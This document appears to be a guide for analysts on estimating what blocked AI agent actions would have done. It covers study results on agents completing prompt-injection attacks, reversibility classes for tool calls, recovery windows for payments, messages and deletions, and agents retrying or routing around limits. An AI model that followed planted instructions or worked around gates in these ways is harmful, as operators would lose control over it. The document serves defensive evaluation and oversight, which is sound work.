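Operators who automate dry runs after every block take a similar risk. If the testing program appends `--dry-run` to whatever the agent wrote, and the agent wrote two commands separated by a semicolon, the flag will apply only to the second. The test will then execute the first command, which the gate had blocked.

Kruegel and colleagues built a tool that ran a matching check from Nessus, a vulnerability scanner, whenever a detection system raised an alert. On a test network, 24 of 6,659 alerts were successful attacks, and the tool identified exactly those 24. The test somewhat favored the tool, because part of the attack traffic also came from Nessus. They also left two decoy machines open to the internet for 14 days. The tool marked 161,166 of 164,415 alerts (98%) on one machine and 78,785 of 79,198 (99.5%) on the other as failed attacks. They confirmed these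 by hand, which was easy because most of the attacks targeted services that didn't exist on the machines.

These failure rates come from worms and scans that hit machines indiscriminately. An agent usually explores a system before it acts, so its commands are much more likely to have a real target. Analysts can still borrow the tool's "undetermined" label, which it gave to alerts for attacks it had no check for. An analyst who has no suitable test for a blocked command should use the same label, because a failure to show that the command would have run is easily mistaken for evidence that it would have failed.

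### How often agents complete harmful actions

Several studies report how often agents that start a harmful action finish it. The rates range from almost never to nearly always, so a general rate is a weak guide when a particular command can't be tested.

Early evidence suggested that agents started following malicious instructions far more often than they completed the attack. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) planted such instructions in copies of GitLab and Reddit, where agents were doing simple tasks such as posting a comment. Across 84 test cases per setup, agents began to follow the instructions in 17% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and its configuration, but achieved the attacker's goal in 0% to 17%. When the researchers reviewed GPT-4o's actions, they found that it often got lost and clicked on unrelated parts of the page. They called this "security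 through incompetence" and warned that the protection could disappear as agents improved.

In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with newer models. They tested eight models on nine simulated websites, using an automated attacker that learned from its earlier attempts. When the attack was a pop-up window, typically posing as a required security check, agents clicked on it in 52.4% of runs. In 17.1% of runs, the attacker's goal, such as an unauthorized purchase or message, had been achieved by the end.

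It would be wrong to divide one figure by the other and conclude that a third of the agents that clicked went on to finish. An agent can follow an attacker's text without clicking the button that the researchers tracked. In attacks hidden in ordinary page text, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never clicked the tracked button but still completed 2.2% of the goals. The averages also hide large differences between models:

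| Model | Clicked on the pop-up | Attacker's goal in place at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 69.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The two models that rarely clicked on pop-ups were still vulnerable when the attacker's text was part of the user's own request. In that setting, GPT-6.1 Sol carried out the attack in 32.5% of runs. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the paper gives 32.9% in its discussion and 39.8% in its table.

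Yang and colleagues found that almost as many attacks succeeded through an agent as directly. They collected 44 known vulnerabilities in web applications, confirmed that each could be exploited directly, and then had a malicious user attempt the same attacks through an agent. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each achieved 40 of the 44 harmful results (91%), and Grok Build, xAI's programming agent, achieved 38 (86%). The four attacks that no agent completed required an operation or input that the applications didn't offer to agents. Grok Build failed two more because of malformed or abandoned calls, but completed one of them when the researchers doubled its limits on time, text and tool calls.

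The applications' interface mattered far more than the agent. With Claude Code, an interface that exposed the applications' functions almost directly let through 95% of the attacks. An interface that accepted only written questions, which a second program translated into operations, let through 39% but supported fewer than half of the legitimate tasks.

Some of the harm reported in this field comes from scoring mistakes. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, examined a test program that had reported a 62.8% attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The program had failed to deliver 39 of its 43 attack texts, and the agent repeatedly saw the same default content instead. The program also counted an attack as successful if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even for the user's legitimate task. With both faults corrected, the model completed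 none of the 43 attacks, though it read the malicious text in 41 of them.

Zero successes in 43 attempts doesn't show that the model is safe, because the true rate could still be as high as about 8%, and Shaw didn't adapt the attacks to the model. The scoring error is clearer in a second comparison, where Shaw applied both rules to the same 258 recorded runs. The success rate was 21.7% when judged by the tool's name and 1.2% when judged by what the agent had asked the tool to do. Analysts can make the same mistake with blocked actions. A log entry containing only "send_email, blocked" doesn't show whether the agent was leaking bank details or answering a customer.

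### Why the rates differ, and why none fits a single command

The studies count different things. Huang and colleagues count a click as engagement, whereas Evtimov and colleagues had a language model judge whether the agent had abandoned its task. Huang and colleagues count a success only if the harm is still in place when the run ends, so an unauthorized change that the agent later reversed counts as a failure. Yang and colleagues count a vulnerability as exploited if any one of at least five attempts works, which gives a higher figure than the success rate of a single attempt.

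Even researchers who use the same benchmark can choose opposite rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts an attack in WASP as successful if the agent is merely diverted from its task. *Render Before Reading* (2026) counts a transfer to the wrong account in the AgentDojo benchmark as a failed attack, even if the agent was trying to do what the attacker asked.

The attacker's position also differs. In WASP and the pop-up tests, the malicious text conflicts with what the user wants, and the agent has to navigate a website built for people. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the attacker is the user, supplies the details of a working attack, and gets every permission prompt approved automatically. Their agents also call functions directly instead of clicking on pages. So the difference between 17% in 2025 and 91% in 2026 isn't evidence that the gap Evtimov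 and colleagues described has closed, although better agents would probably narrow it.

None of these rates can replace testing a blocked command, for two reasons. The first is that the test environments guarantee that the harm is possible. Evtimov and colleagues checked that an agent could achieve every attacker goal on their websites, Huang and colleagues used only goals that their sites supported, and Yang and colleagues included only vulnerabilities that they had already exploited. Their results therefore rarely involve invented targets, missing programs or closed routes, which are the main things an analyst has to rule out.

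The second is that a rate measured from the start of an attack covers many steps at which the agent can fail, while a gate often blocks the last one. Suppose a pop-up has led an agent to a payment page, and a gate blocks its click on "Confirm transfer". The 17.1% is calculated over all runs, including those in which the agent ignored the pop-up or never reached such a page, but this agent only had the click left. Whether the transfer would have gone through depends on the account's balance, the bank's checks, and whether the recipient's account exists.

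An operator's own records are a closer comparison. If the same agent issued 200 deletion commands last month that no gate stopped, and 30 of them failed, then 15% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a blocked deletion would have failed. The actual chance may differ because gates tend to stop unusual commands, which are more likely to name a system that the agent has never used. Its earlier successes are weak evidence about the target, the route or the credential on such a system.

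## Which effects could not have been undone?

If a blocked command would have run, the analyst still has to work out how much of the damage would have lasted. Sometimes a person could have restored the earlier state, for example by replacing an overwritten file with a saved copy. Sometimes a later act could have compensated for the change without restoring anything, as when a shop refunds a mistaken charge. Sometimes neither would have been possible, as when a stranger has read a patient's medical record.

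The difference between restoration and compensation comes from database research. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem described "sagas", which split a long transaction into steps and pair each step with another that compensates for it if something later goes wrong. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents, applies the idea to tool calls. It separates the agent's context, which a program can always roll back by deleting the latest text, from the outside world, which nobody can roll back completely. Rewinding an agent's session therefore does not restore anything the agent changed outside its context.

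*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, explains that payments, messages and deletions often cannot literally be undone because the agent does not own them. Only 27 of the 435 works in its sample offered any way to roll back. An analyst should therefore look for recovery options in the target system, such as backups and refund rules, before assuming the agent's own software provides any.

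### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint on classifying agent actions, give three requirements for restoring a state exactly:

- Record: a version history or a copy made beforehand holds the whole earlier state.
- Rights: whoever is undoing the action can already write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outside observer: nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

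For `dropdb customers`, last night's backup only partly meets the record requirement, because 2,000 records had changed since. If the company also archives PostgreSQL's log of changes, it could have rebuilt the database up to the moment before the deletion. Customers might also have acted on the changed state, for example by opening a new account after finding theirs missing. The restored database would then have listed them twice.

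The rights requirement needs adjusting for a blocked action. Waghmare and Sufi want to decide whether an agent may act unsupervised, so they ask what the agent or the person behind it could repair alone. An analyst wants to know whether anyone could have repaired the damage. If a database administrator could have restored the backup, the damage would have been repairable, and the time needed to reach the administrator would have delayed the repair.

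### Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes:

| Class | Name | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a file |
| R1 | Restorable | All three requirements hold | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further act reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a limited, predictable cost | Creating a database table that the agent can delete again |
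| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort; changes to access, credentials or availability also belong here | Removing a colleague's access to a system |
| R4 | Irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Emailing a customer list to an outsider |

They suggest letting an agent take R0 and R1 actions alone. R2 actions would require a person's approval or an agreed budget, R3 actions would require approval each time, and an agent would never take an R4 action on its own authority.

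A call's class is based on the worst effect it would have if it succeeded as requested, so the class doesn't indicate whether the command would have run. A call intended to deliver content to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete the stored message. If a call makes a change that only happens to trigger a notification, its class depends on the change itself. Waghmare and Sufi concede that the boundary between intended delivery and incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

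Their classifier also assigns R4 to any tool it does not recognise. That is sensible caution for a gate, but an analyst who copies the label would report permanent damage only because the tool was missing from a list. The right entry for an unrecognised tool is "unknown".

### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. They put 333 tools in R0 (no changes), 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4 (irreversible). By these draft labels, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything can do something irreversible.

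MCP lets a server attach hints to a tool, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes and could compare them with their own labels for 481 tools. The labels differed for 118 tools (24.5%). The hints implied a worse class for 85 and a milder one for 33, and ten tools labeled irreversible in the registry had a read-only hint. The labels differed for all 13 compensable tools because the hints cannot express compensation. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether an agent would need approval. Neither set of labels is a verified standard, but an analyst who sees "read-only" in a tool's description should still check what the tool does.

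Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, leaving out two Stripe tools for lack of evidence. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools (50.7%), were higher for 67 and lower for six. Agreement was lowest for the 31 tools the registry labelled "restorable". Sufi rated one of them as restorable, 15 as compensable, ten as hard to recover and five as irreversible. The differences often came from assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who would have done the repair.

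This review is weak evidence about which labels are correct. Sufi co-wrote the paper and made 139 of the 148 ratings by approving an AI system's proposals in batches. At least one proposal was wrong, because it overlooked an option that lets a search tool write a file. AI also helped draft the registry. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the 50.7% measures neither accuracy nor independent agreement. The classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules.

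They also replayed 2,158 recorded runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had worked on two public benchmarks. In 29 runs, they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. A gate built on the classes would have required approval before that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler gate that requires approval before every write would have done so in 18. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the new gate would have required approval 1,904 times and the simpler one 1,895 times.

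All 11 additional cases depend on treating a web request as a possible disclosure once the agent has read data. When Waghmare and Sufi treated such requests as ordinary reading, the count fell back to 18. They don't claim that the gate would prevent attacks in general. The assumption matters for blocked actions because a web address can contain private text, so a blocked request that looks like reading could have sent that text to a stranger.

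### When restoring a copy erases later work

Even a perfect copy can do damage if people have kept working since the action. Waghmare and Sufi edited test files as an agent might, sometimes added a colleague's later edit, and then tried to undo the agent's edit in three ways:

| After the agent's edit | Put the whole saved copy back | Put it back only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
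|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores it | Restores it | Restores it |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and changes nothing | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and changes nothing | Stops and changes nothing |

Each result was the same for all four variants of the file. In a database test with a similar outcome, an agent's tool created a table, somebody added a row, and the undo deleted the table. The database then matched its original state exactly, but the row was gone.

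In the ordinary case, undoing the latest commit in Git, the version-control program, reversed the agent's commit. If a contributor had since added another commit, the same undo removed that commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file stayed on disk. If the agent's commit had completed a merge in progress, the undo restored the files but lost the markers that record the merge.

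Reopening a closed browser tab did not always restore unsaved text. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor, the kind with formatting buttons, was lost in all three unless the page had saved it. So the effect a blocked "close tab" would have had depends on the browser, what someone had typed in the tab, and where the page stored it.

These are all small tests on invented data. Waghmare and Sufi chose them to probe particular claims, so the results can't show how often recovery fails in practice. The later edits came strictly after the agent's, so the tests don't cover two people writing at the same moment. They also don't cover expired backups, changed permissions or live systems.

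A delayed recovery creates this problem on a larger scale. If PocketOS had replaced the old backup it was running on with the recovered database, it would have lost the bookings that customers had re-entered by hand. For a blocked deletion, the analyst should therefore ask how old the backup was and how staff would have combined it with any data entered after the deletion.

### Payments

Card payments go through several stages, and an action that is free to cancel at one stage can only be compensated at the next. Suppose a gate stops an agent that is about to charge a customer $900 by mistake:

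1. Authorisation. The customer's bank reserves the $900, and the seller can still cancel at no cost.
2. Capture. The seller takes the reserved money. On most websites this follows immediately.
3. Refund. Once the payment has succeeded, the seller can return the money but can no longer cancel.
4. Dispute. If the seller doesn't refund, the customer can ask the bank to take the money back, typically within about 120 days.

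The blocked request may show which stage the action would have reached. According to Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*, a request that sets `capture_method` to `manual` only reserves the money. If the seller doesn't capture it in time, the hold lapses and the customer's bank releases the funds. The hold usually lasts seven days for online card payments and two days for most in-person payments.

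These periods depend on the provider. Stripe gives seven days for an online Mastercard payment, while the Dutch payment company Mollie gives 30 in *Place a hold for a payment*. Mollie also warns that it can't guarantee that a hold will be released early, because the customer's bank decides whether and when to release it. So even a cancelled hold could have left a customer without access to $900 for days.

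Refunding a captured payment compensates the customer but doesn't undo the charge. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* says that the customer sees the money about five to ten business days later. The seller doesn't get the original processing fees back, and Stripe's *Understanding fees for refunded payments* adds that this includes currency-conversion fees. A refund can also fail, for example because the customer has closed the account, and the seller then has to find another way to return the money. With bank debits, if the customer's bank is disputing the payment when the seller refunds it, the customer may be paid twice. A refund soon after the charge comes closest to undoing it, because it may go through as a reversal, which removes the charge from the customer's statement.

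An agent's mistaken refunds are harder to undo. Stripe lets a seller cancel some card refunds for a short period, but only by hand in its dashboard and only if the refund wasn't processed as a reversal. After that, the seller has to ask the customer to pay again. But Stripe sends refunds only to the original payment method and never lets them total more than the original charge. If a gate stopped an agent that had been tricked into "refunding" a stranger, the stranger could have received money only if they had already paid the company.

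Past payments can show how staff dealt with similar mistakes, but an analyst who counts refunds in old records may be counting holds that never took any money. Until the version of 31 March 2025, Stripe's programming interface set a payment's `refunded` field to true if the seller cancelled the payment before capture, according to the company's *remove refund from partial capture and payment cancellation flow* (2025).

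### Instant and blockchain transfers

An instant bank transfer can't be cancelled once it has been accepted. The two US networks for these transfers are The Clearing House's RTP and the Federal Reserve's FedNow. The Clearing House's *Payments Pulse* (2023) answers a question from a bank whose customer had paid the wrong person over RTP. The payment is final, but the sending bank can ask for the money back. The receiving bank normally has ten banking days to reply and can refuse. The sending bank can't ask again after that reply.

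FedNow works in much the same way. Under the Federal Reserve's *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026), a payment becomes final when the service records it, and the recipient's bank has to make the money available within seconds. The sender's bank should send any return request within 60 calendar days, and the recipient's bank may return all, part or none of the money. The one narrow exception is that if a compliance check raises a concern about the recipient, the receiving bank can accept the payment without passing it on, normally until midnight on the next business day. A misdirected payment held this way might have been returned, but an analyst would need a reason to think the recipient would have triggered the check.

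Slower payment systems don't always give the sender more control. For Fedwire, which banks use for large transfers, the Federal Reserve's *Format Frequently Asked Questions* also describes a return request that the receiving bank can refuse.

A payer can sometimes be compensated for an irrevocable payment. Benton (2025) explains in *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services* that a bank may owe a consumer a refund for an unauthorized transfer even though it can't get the money back from FedNow, in which case the bank bears the loss. These rules cover only personal and household accounts, so a company whose agent pays the wrong supplier can't rely on them. Even for a consumer, a bank might not treat an agent's payment as unauthorized, because the consumer gave the agent access.

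Bitcoin has no bank that can reverse a transfer. Before the network includes a transfer in a block, the sender can sometimes replace it with one that pays a higher fee. Once several more blocks have followed, nobody can reverse the transfer in practice. By contrast, Tether and Circle, which issue digital tokens tied to the dollar, can freeze tokens at a given address. A freeze stops the recipient from spending the tokens, but it doesn't return them to the sender.

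### Messages

Sources differ on how to classify messages. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical programs, treats a mistaken notification as compensable because a cancellation message can follow it. Waghmare and Sufi would rate the same message R4 if the agent meant to send it to an outsider. The disagreement is about what one is trying to restore, since a correction can stop readers from acting on a message but can't make them forget it.

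For a blocked message, the useful question is how many readers would have acted before a correction arrived. Suppose a gate stops an agent from telling 600 customers that their orders are cancelled, and a member of staff would have sent a correction two hours later. The company's mailing records show that about a quarter of customers open such emails within two hours, so 150 would have read the first message before the second arrived. If 20 of those had already bought the item elsewhere, the correction would have spared the other 580 and come too late for those 20. (The figures are invented, but many mailing services record when people open emails.)

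Recall features undo less than their names suggest. Gmail's "undo send" delays a message by up to 30 seconds. The delay is a feature of Gmail's own apps, so an analyst shouldn't assume it would have applied to an agent using the API. Outlook can recall a message only from mailboxes in the sender's own organisation. Deleting a post in a chat program removes it from the channel but not from any email notifications already sent.

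Some messages go to programs that act on them immediately. An email to a support address can open a ticket, and a word in a chat channel can trigger a bot to release new software. Deleting the message afterwards doesn't close the ticket or withdraw the release. The analyst has to find out which programs would have received the message and classify each of their effects separately, because a new ticket is quick to close but a software release might have reached every customer.

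### Disclosed secrets

Once an outsider has read a secret, nobody can undo that, but how much harm follows depends on whether the owner can make the secret useless. If the agent had posted a password or an access key, the owner could have revoked it, limiting the damage to whatever somebody did with it before then. The owner can't revoke medical records, customers' home addresses or unpublished plans, so outsiders could have continued to use them.

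For a revocable secret, the analyst needs to know where it would have appeared and what it gave access to. Automated scanners search public code repositories for new keys, so a key posted there is unsafe almost immediately. Deleting the file doesn't make the key safe again, because Git keeps earlier versions and other people may already have copied the repository. Mythos 5's malicious package reached real systems in the short time it was online.

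A disclosure can do less harm when its audience is limited. If an agent sends a salary list to the company's outside accountant instead of its payroll office, the list reaches one identifiable person, who is used to confidential papers and would probably delete it on request. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme puts this in R4, along with posting the list on a public website. That is correct, because neither disclosure is reversible, but the label doesn't measure harm, so the analyst should also report who would have received the information.

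### Deletions with a retention period

Many services keep deleted things for a while, which turns an irreversible action into one that somebody can restore within a recovery window. The length of the window is usually in the product's documentation. The details of the blocked command then determine whether it would have applied:

| What the agent tried to delete | Usual recovery window | What removes the window |
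|---|---|---|
| A file in Google Drive | 30 days in the trash | Emptying the trash |
| A password in AWS Secrets Manager | 7 to 30 days | The option `--force-delete-without-recovery` in the command |
| A file in an AWS storage bucket that keeps old versions | Until a cleanup rule removes the old version | Naming the specific version in the request |
| An encryption key in AWS's key service | 7 to 30 days | Nothing, because AWS doesn't allow immediate deletion |

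The same deletion can have different recovery windows depending on how the request arrives. Railway's dashboard and API, for example, had different windows at the time of the PocketOS deletion. An AWS storage bucket keeps old versions only if somebody turned that setting on before the deletion. Backups can't restore the data if they were on the deleted disk, as they were at PocketOS.

An encryption key is a special case because AWS stops it from working as soon as the waiting period starts. Any program that needs the key would have begun to fail within minutes, and somebody would probably have investigated. Deleting a file from a forgotten folder causes no such failures to alert anyone.

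### The race between detection and the recovery window

A recovery window only helps if somebody notices in time. If *D* is the time from the action until somebody notices, *R* the time from then until that person has restored the data, and *W* the length of the window, an effect is recoverable only if

*D* + *R* < *W*

*POLAR* (2026), a system that scores how reversible an agent's calls are, uses a similar cut-off. An undo that works only under a condition, such as a deadline, gets full weight while the condition holds and zero afterwards. Compensation gets a reduced weight, depending on what would still be lost, and an external side effect gets zero. For a blocked action, the analyst has to check whether the deadline would have passed by the time somebody attempted the repair, because every undo window is still open at the moment of the block.

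Suppose an agent tries to delete an archive of 9,000 signed contracts at 9 p.m. on a Friday, and a gate stops it. The storage provider keeps deleted archives for 48 hours, so the company could have restored this one until 9 p.m. on Sunday. But staff use the archive only on weekdays, and the first person to notice would have been someone looking for a contract at 9 a.m. on Monday, 12 hours too late. The company would have had to use its separate weekly copy and would have lost the 140 contracts signed since that copy was made.

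Small changes reverse that result. The company needs 62 hours, including two for the repair, so a 72-hour window would have been enough. If the agent had issued the command on Wednesday at 9 p.m., somebody would have noticed on Thursday morning and restored everything by 11 a.m., 14 hours after the deletion. Any deletion after 11 a.m. on Saturday of the same weekend would also have been recoverable.

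People tend to take longest to notice the loss of data they use least. If a shop's order database disappears, customers complain within minutes, so a 48-hour recovery window is ample. Old backups, audit logs and archives can be missing for months before anyone looks for them, so the same window may barely protect them. An estimate based on how quickly a company notices an outage would be too optimistic for this kind of data.

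The action could have caused harm even inside the window. In the Wednesday case, the archive would still have been missing for 14 hours, and restoring it on Thursday would have been too late for anyone who needed a contract on Wednesday night for a court deadline.

For payments and leaked keys, the official window for undoing an action can be much longer than the useful one. A bank has 60 days to ask for the return of a FedNow payment, but a dishonest recipient can move the money within minutes. In that case, the relevant deadline is when the recipient would have withdrawn it. If the recipient was the company's regular supplier, the money would probably have stayed in the account for weeks, and the supplier would have had good reason to send it back.

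### Evidence for an assumed detection time

The analyst can't use the real time of discovery, because staff learned of the action from the block, which produced the denial in the log and the message to the user. Several other kinds of evidence can support an estimate of when staff would have discovered the action without the block.

It is often best to start by checking how often the target was used. The deletion would have caused errors at once if the access log shows requests every few seconds, but probably not if the last request was eight months ago. Logs from previous weekends are more useful here than the average over a month.

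An alert counts if somebody can show that it worked. The analyst should check whether a rule covered this kind of event at the time, where it sent its message, and who was on duty. If the alert went to a mailbox that nobody reads until Monday, the detection time is still 60 hours. Deleting a similar archive in a test system shows whether the alert fires. Without a test, the analyst is only assuming that it works, and the same is true of the remaining controls.

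The session may show whether a person was watching. A user who was answering the agent's questions a minute before the block would probably have seen the result of the deletion. If the agent was running unattended overnight, there is no similar reason to expect that anyone would have seen it.

The operator's past incidents give actual times from the event to the first complaint, but the records leave out mistakes that nobody has found yet, so the average is too short. An analyst who looked at Anthropic's known incidents in June 2026, for example, would have seen no sign of the January break-in.

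Repair time needs separate evidence, ideally from a recent restore drill, because a drill includes the time spent finding the right person and password. If only the provider can restore the data, its response time counts too. Crane's wait for Railway's answer would alone have exceeded a 24-hour window.

When there is too little evidence to give a single figure for detection time, the analyst can work backwards from the end of the window. In the contracts example, the repair takes two hours, so somebody would have had to notice the loss by 7 p.m. on Sunday. The operator may not know the average detection time, but can probably say whether anyone would have opened the archive that weekend. If almost certainly nobody would have, the credible outcome is the loss of 140 contracts. If a colleague sometimes works on Sundays, the analyst should report both outcomes and give that colleague's habits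 as the reason for the uncertainty.

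## What would the agent have done next?

An agent that gets an error usually tries again, so it may not be enough to know whether one command would have worked. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a company's customer records into a database with a new layout. The agent exports the records to a file and tries to run `dropdb custmers`, but a gate blocks the command. The agent's account owns the real `customers` database, and no other client is using it. PostgreSQL would have returned an error saying that "custmers" does not exist. The agent would probably have corrected the spelling, deleted `customers`, created a new database and loaded the exported file.

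An analyst can describe what would have happened at three scopes:

| Scope | What it covers | Outcome here |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | This exact command, once | An error message, and nothing lost |
| Call with corrected retries | The command and any fixes the agent would have made to get it to work | The customer database is gone |
| Whole course of action | Everything the agent would have done until it finished or gave up | A new database, without the 300 changes that customers made after the export |

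A wider scope isn't always the more cautious choice. The harm is far worse with corrected retries than for the single call, but it is small again over the whole course of action, because the agent would have put most of the records back. If the disk had filled up during the export, the file would have been incomplete, and the company would have had to use last night's backup.

The analyst also has to decide whether the gate is still there when the agent retries. If it is missing for only one call, it probably blocks the corrected command too. If it is missing for the rest of the session, as the table assumes, the corrected command deletes the database. The realistic choice depends on how the first command would have got through. A user who approved `dropdb custmers` without reading it would probably have approved the corrected version as well. A classifier that let the first command through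 by a rare mistake would probably have caught the next one.

### The case for each scope

An analyst who considers only the blocked call can work from the exact command in the log and check the target, the credential and the state of the database. Two analysts should reach the same answer this way, without guessing what a language model would have written next. But a typing mistake can decide the result. If the call would have failed only because the agent misspelled the target's name, an operator who reads "nothing would have happened" may leave the credential in place, and the next agent may spell the name correctly.

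The reason to look beyond the blocked action is that agents seldom give up at the first failure. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks, first without restrictions and then under company-style limits on network access, files and administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so the agents saw them as ordinary errors. In attempts where agents hit the network limit, they hit it 10.5 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for limits on administrator rights. The share of attempts that ended early was 2.4% without restrictions and 2.7% with them.

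The agents also found other routes. On 32 of the tasks, the limits broke the benchmark's official solution, but the agents' success rate fell only from 70.3% to 54.5%. Davidovich and colleagues had confirmed that each of these tasks still had a permitted solution, so the success rate would be lower where none exists. These were also harmless programming tasks, and the agents may behave differently when the blocked step is a deletion.

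A failed call can therefore be a poor guide to how a run ends. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a paper on training programming agents, likewise notes that when a run branches off from a recorded one, an immediately invalid action need not make the branch fail, because the agent may recover in later actions.

Agents respond differently to a refusal than to an ordinary error, and the refusal's wording affects what they do next. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that checks customer-service agents' calls against formal rules. When the gate named the broken rule and gave a hint, agents repeated fewer blocked calls than when it only refused, and they recovered 48 actions instead of 34. In the paper's example, text planted in a tool's output leads an agent to try to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. The gate refuses, the agent asks the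 customer to confirm, and the gate admits the reissued call. So the call after a refusal can be a harmless version of the blocked one.

Anthropic similarly reports that after a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. This doesn't show what Claude would have done if the call had gone through and failed because of a spelling error.

### Evidence that the agent would have corrected the call

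An analyst can look at how the agent handled earlier errors in the session. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software, sorts recoveries into types that make a useful checklist: repeating the same call, adjusting its parameters, switching tools, looking up the correct value, waiting, or giving up. If the agent had earlier misspelled a table name, looked up the right one and tried again, it would probably have done the same with `custmers`.

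The log after the block may contain even better evidence. If the agent listed the databases and then issued `dropdb customers`, the log shows the corrected command. If the agent issued no more commands, the analyst learns less than they would after an ordinary error, because Claude Code tells the agent not to work around a block.

Conditions may change before an agent retries an action. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) studied software that saves an agent's progress and resumes it after an interruption. They point out that the agent's permission may have changed in the meantime and that nobody may know whether the first attempt took effect. They scored 336 scripted recoveries against the outside provider's record of effects, which the recovering program could not see. Their results separate the roles of the current permission, the provider's rules and the observations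 the program had kept.

An analyst who predicts a retry has to check whether the first attempt succeeded and how the system handles repeated requests. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, the connection drops, and a gate stops the second attempt. If the first payment went through, the second would have paid the supplier twice, unless the payment provider recognises repeated requests.

### Replaying a log with AGENT-RISK

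Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, published a method in October for predicting what an agent would do under a different gate. They wrote it for organisations that want to know how risky a change is before making it. Their starting point is a log from a gate that let every call run. A second model, the monitor, had given each call a risk score. The method has five steps:

1. Declare the new gate, how to count an episode (one recorded run) that the gate stops, and the rule for approving the gate.
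2. Replay each logged episode up to the first call that the new gate would have treated differently.
3. Read off what the log settles. If the gate would never have acted, the recorded outcome stands. If it would have stopped the episode, the declared value applies.
4. Resolve the episodes in which the agent would have carried on after a refusal, by finding similar logged cases, rerunning them from a saved state, or calculating the best and worst possible results.
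5. Decide, or name the evidence that is still missing.

They illustrate this with an invented episode of four calls, numbered from 0, with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The new gate blocks any call that scores above 0.94, so it lets calls 0 and 1 run and blocks call 2.

- What is the stop worth? No log from the old gate contains a stop, so somebody has to declare a value. Zhao and colleagues count the task as failed, keep any harm that had already happened, and add none afterwards.
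- Did the stop prevent the harm? Suppose the log records only that harm occurred somewhere in the episode. If it occurred at call 1, the gate acted too late. If it occurred at call 3, the gate would have prevented it.
- What if the gate lets the agent try again? The agent would then act after a refusal that the log doesn't contain, so the log alone can give only a range.

The value declared for a stopped episode is also an assumption, because the user may then run the dangerous command by hand. In one set of 1,000 episodes, 372 stopped before any harm. If a share *p* of those later led to harm, the overall harm rate would rise from 3.9% to 3.9% + 37.2% × *p*, passing 10% when *p* is about 16%.

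An analyst with a blocked action has the opposite problem, because the gate did act and the analyst wants to know what would have happened without it. Zhao and colleagues note that a log from a strict gate can't show what would have happened under a looser one. In the four-call episode, the strict gate's log would include calls 0 and 1 but not the original call 3. To learn what would have followed without the block, the analyst needs other evidence, such as a snapshot rerun, in which the analyst restores a saved copy of the environment from just before the block and lets the agent continue from there.

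### How well snapshot reruns predicted live runs

Zhao and colleagues tested reruns on 7,200 episodes in which an agent did programming tasks in a sandbox. An episode counted as harmful if the agent broke one of four rules, which forbade accessing the network, changing files outside two folders, running destructive commands outside those folders, and gaining administrator rights. The researchers saved a copy of the sandbox before every call that the monitor scored above a low threshold.

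They then took two gates that refuse risky calls and allow two retries. Gate 1 would have blocked at least one call in 14% of the episodes, and the stricter Gate 2 in 41%. For each of these episodes, they restored the copy from just before the first block, refused the call and let the agent continue. They fixed their predictions before looking at live runs with the same gates.

| Share of episodes with harm | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
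|---|---|---|
| Possible range from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Log plus snapshot reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The figure for Gate 2 combines three groups of episodes. In 4,271 episodes, the gate would never have acted, and 387 of those were harmful. In another 92, it would have acted only at the last step, when the agent had no further moves, and 23 of those were already harmful. Zhao and colleagues reran the remaining 2,837 and found harm in 730. The total is (387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200, or 15.8%.

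Both predictions were within 1.5 percentage points of the live results, the margin Zhao and colleagues had set beforehand. Their rule allowed harm in at most 25% of episodes and required success in at least 37%. Gate 2 passed and Gate 1 failed in both the reruns and the live runs, while the log alone wasn't enough to judge either gate. However, the live harm rate was slightly higher than the rerun rate in all four of their comparisons of this kind, so reruns may understate harm a little.

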